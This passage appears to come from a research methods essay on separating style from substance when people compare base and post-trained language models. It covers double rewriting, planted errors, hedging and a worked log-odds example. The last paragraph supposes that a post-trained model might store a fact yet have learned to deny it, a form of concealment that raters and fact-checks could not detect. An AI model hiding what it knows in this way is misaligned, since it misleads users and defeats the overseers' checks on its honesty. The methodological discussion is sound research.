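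No published study seems to have used this whole design with human raters. Lin and colleagues had people compare a prompted base model with a post-trained one, and Anand and colleagues used three versions and collected a few human judgements. Neither study kept the claims fixed and checked them one by one.

### How rewriting goes wrong

Language models asked to rewrite a text tend to fix things they were told to leave alone. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to change one feature of film reviews and nothing else, and it nearly always corrected the typos as well. To test how much this matters, they added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then measured whether the first letter affected a reward model's score, which it shouldn't. Comparing each original with its rewrite made it look as if starting with a vowel lowered the score, because the rewrites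 had fewer typos.

They solved this by rewriting each text twice and comparing the first rewrite with the second, which changed the feature back. Both texts had then lost their typos, and the false effect almost disappeared. With several leading reward models, this method also found a much smaller preference for length than a simple comparison of long and short answers did.

In the three-way comparison, the researcher can rewrite the polished base answer back into plain prose and use that in place of the original base answer. The post-trained answers should go through the rewriter too, so that no version benefits from corrections the others didn't get. The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same whether it adds or removes polish, and that they affect ratings equally regardless of style. Reber and colleagues tested the method on reward models, not on people.

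Rewriting twice doesn't help if the rewriter corrects a false claim, because the correction stays in the text and makes the base model look more knowledgeable. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), a study of language models as judges, uses prompts that tell the rewriter to change only the style and leave factual errors in place. The rewriter may still correct some errors, so the researcher should plant known errors in the answers and count how many survive. Someone should also compare the claims before and after each rewrite, and send back any answer that has gained, lost or changed one.

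Researchers should decide how to handle hedges before rewriting the base model's answers. Changing "I think it's Rome" to "It's Rome" makes the answer sound more like a chatbot's, but it also changes the stated confidence. The safest choice is to keep each claim's stated confidence in the main rewrite and make a second rewrite that matches the post-trained model's confidence. The difference in ratings between the two shows how much the added confidence affects raters.

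A rewrite can also fail to change the style enough. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) has a check for this, in which raters score from 1 to 5 whether two texts seem to be by the same person in the same mood, even if the content differs. If the rewritten answers score low when paired with the post-trained ones, some of the difference in style remains.

### A worked example

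Suppose the post-trained answers beat the base answers 75% of the time but beat the rewritten ones only 58% of the time. Win rates aren't additive, so the calculation uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which equal differences in strength in the Bradley–Terry model.

| Comparison | Win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Post-trained against base | 75% | 1.10 |
| Post-trained against rewritten | 58% | 0.32 |
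| Rewritten against base, if the effects add up | 68% | 0.78 |

Matching the style reduced the gap from 1.10 to 0.32, so presentation accounts for about 71% of it (0.78 / 1.10). If the effects are additive, raters should prefer the rewritten answers to the base answers about 68% of the time. Raters also compare these two sets of answers directly, which tests that assumption.

If the rewritten answers instead win 75% of the time, presentation accounts for the whole gap by one calculation and for 71% by the other. This can happen if raters choose the tidier answer when one looks messy, and read the content closely only when both look good. The researcher should report both figures.

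The samples have to be large. With 400 independent comparisons per pairing, the 71% has a margin of error of about 19 points, and any result between 60% and 76% in the third pairing would fit the assumption. With 1,600, that range narrows to about 64% to 72%.

Passing this test shows only that one strength per version can explain the three results; polish could still help weak answers more than good ones. To find out, the researcher needs a fourth version, the post-trained model's answer rewritten in the base model's plain style. If polish helps both models' answers equally, this version should beat the base answer 58% of the time and the polished post-trained answer 32% of the time.

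Interpreting the remaining 0.32 requires the fact-check. If 78% of the claims are true in the base answers and 79% in the post-trained ones, the lead probably has little to do with knowledge. The post-trained model may instead choose more relevant facts or answer the question the user meant to ask. If the figures are 78% and 90%, the model became more accurate, and the 58% may understate the improvement because raters miss many errors.

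### What a flawed comparison can still show

Even without style control, comparing a base model with its post-trained version shows which one people would rather use, and that may be all a product team wants to know. Style control would remove some of the effect of presentation from people's votes.

An imperfect rewrite is still useful if the researcher knows the direction of its error. A rewriter that fixes mistakes or adds facts also improves the content, so the estimated share of the preference due to presentation is too high. If raters still clearly prefer the post-trained model's answers, that is strong evidence that their content is better. Incomplete restyling makes presentation look less important than it is. If both problems occur, the estimate can be too high or too low.

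### What it can't show about honesty

A fact-check can't show what a model "believes". A base model's beliefs are hard even to define, because it learned to continue texts by millions of authors, some of them mistaken. When it gives a wrong answer, that may be a good prediction of what a confused person would write next.

The researcher can still count how often each version's hedged and unhedged claims are true, as in the test of tone. If the difference between those two rates is larger in the post-trained model, its wording has become a better guide to its accuracy.

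The most suspicious result would be a base model that usually answers correctly and a post-trained version that confidently gives a wrong answer. Lin and colleagues found a case like this. With polished examples in its prompt, the base version of Mistral 7B correctly said that Facebook's parent company had changed its name to Meta, while the post-trained version denied the change. Lin and colleagues think the model forgot the fact during training. But a model that still stored the fact and had learned not to reveal it could give the same answer, and neither the votes nor the fact-check would distinguish the two cases.
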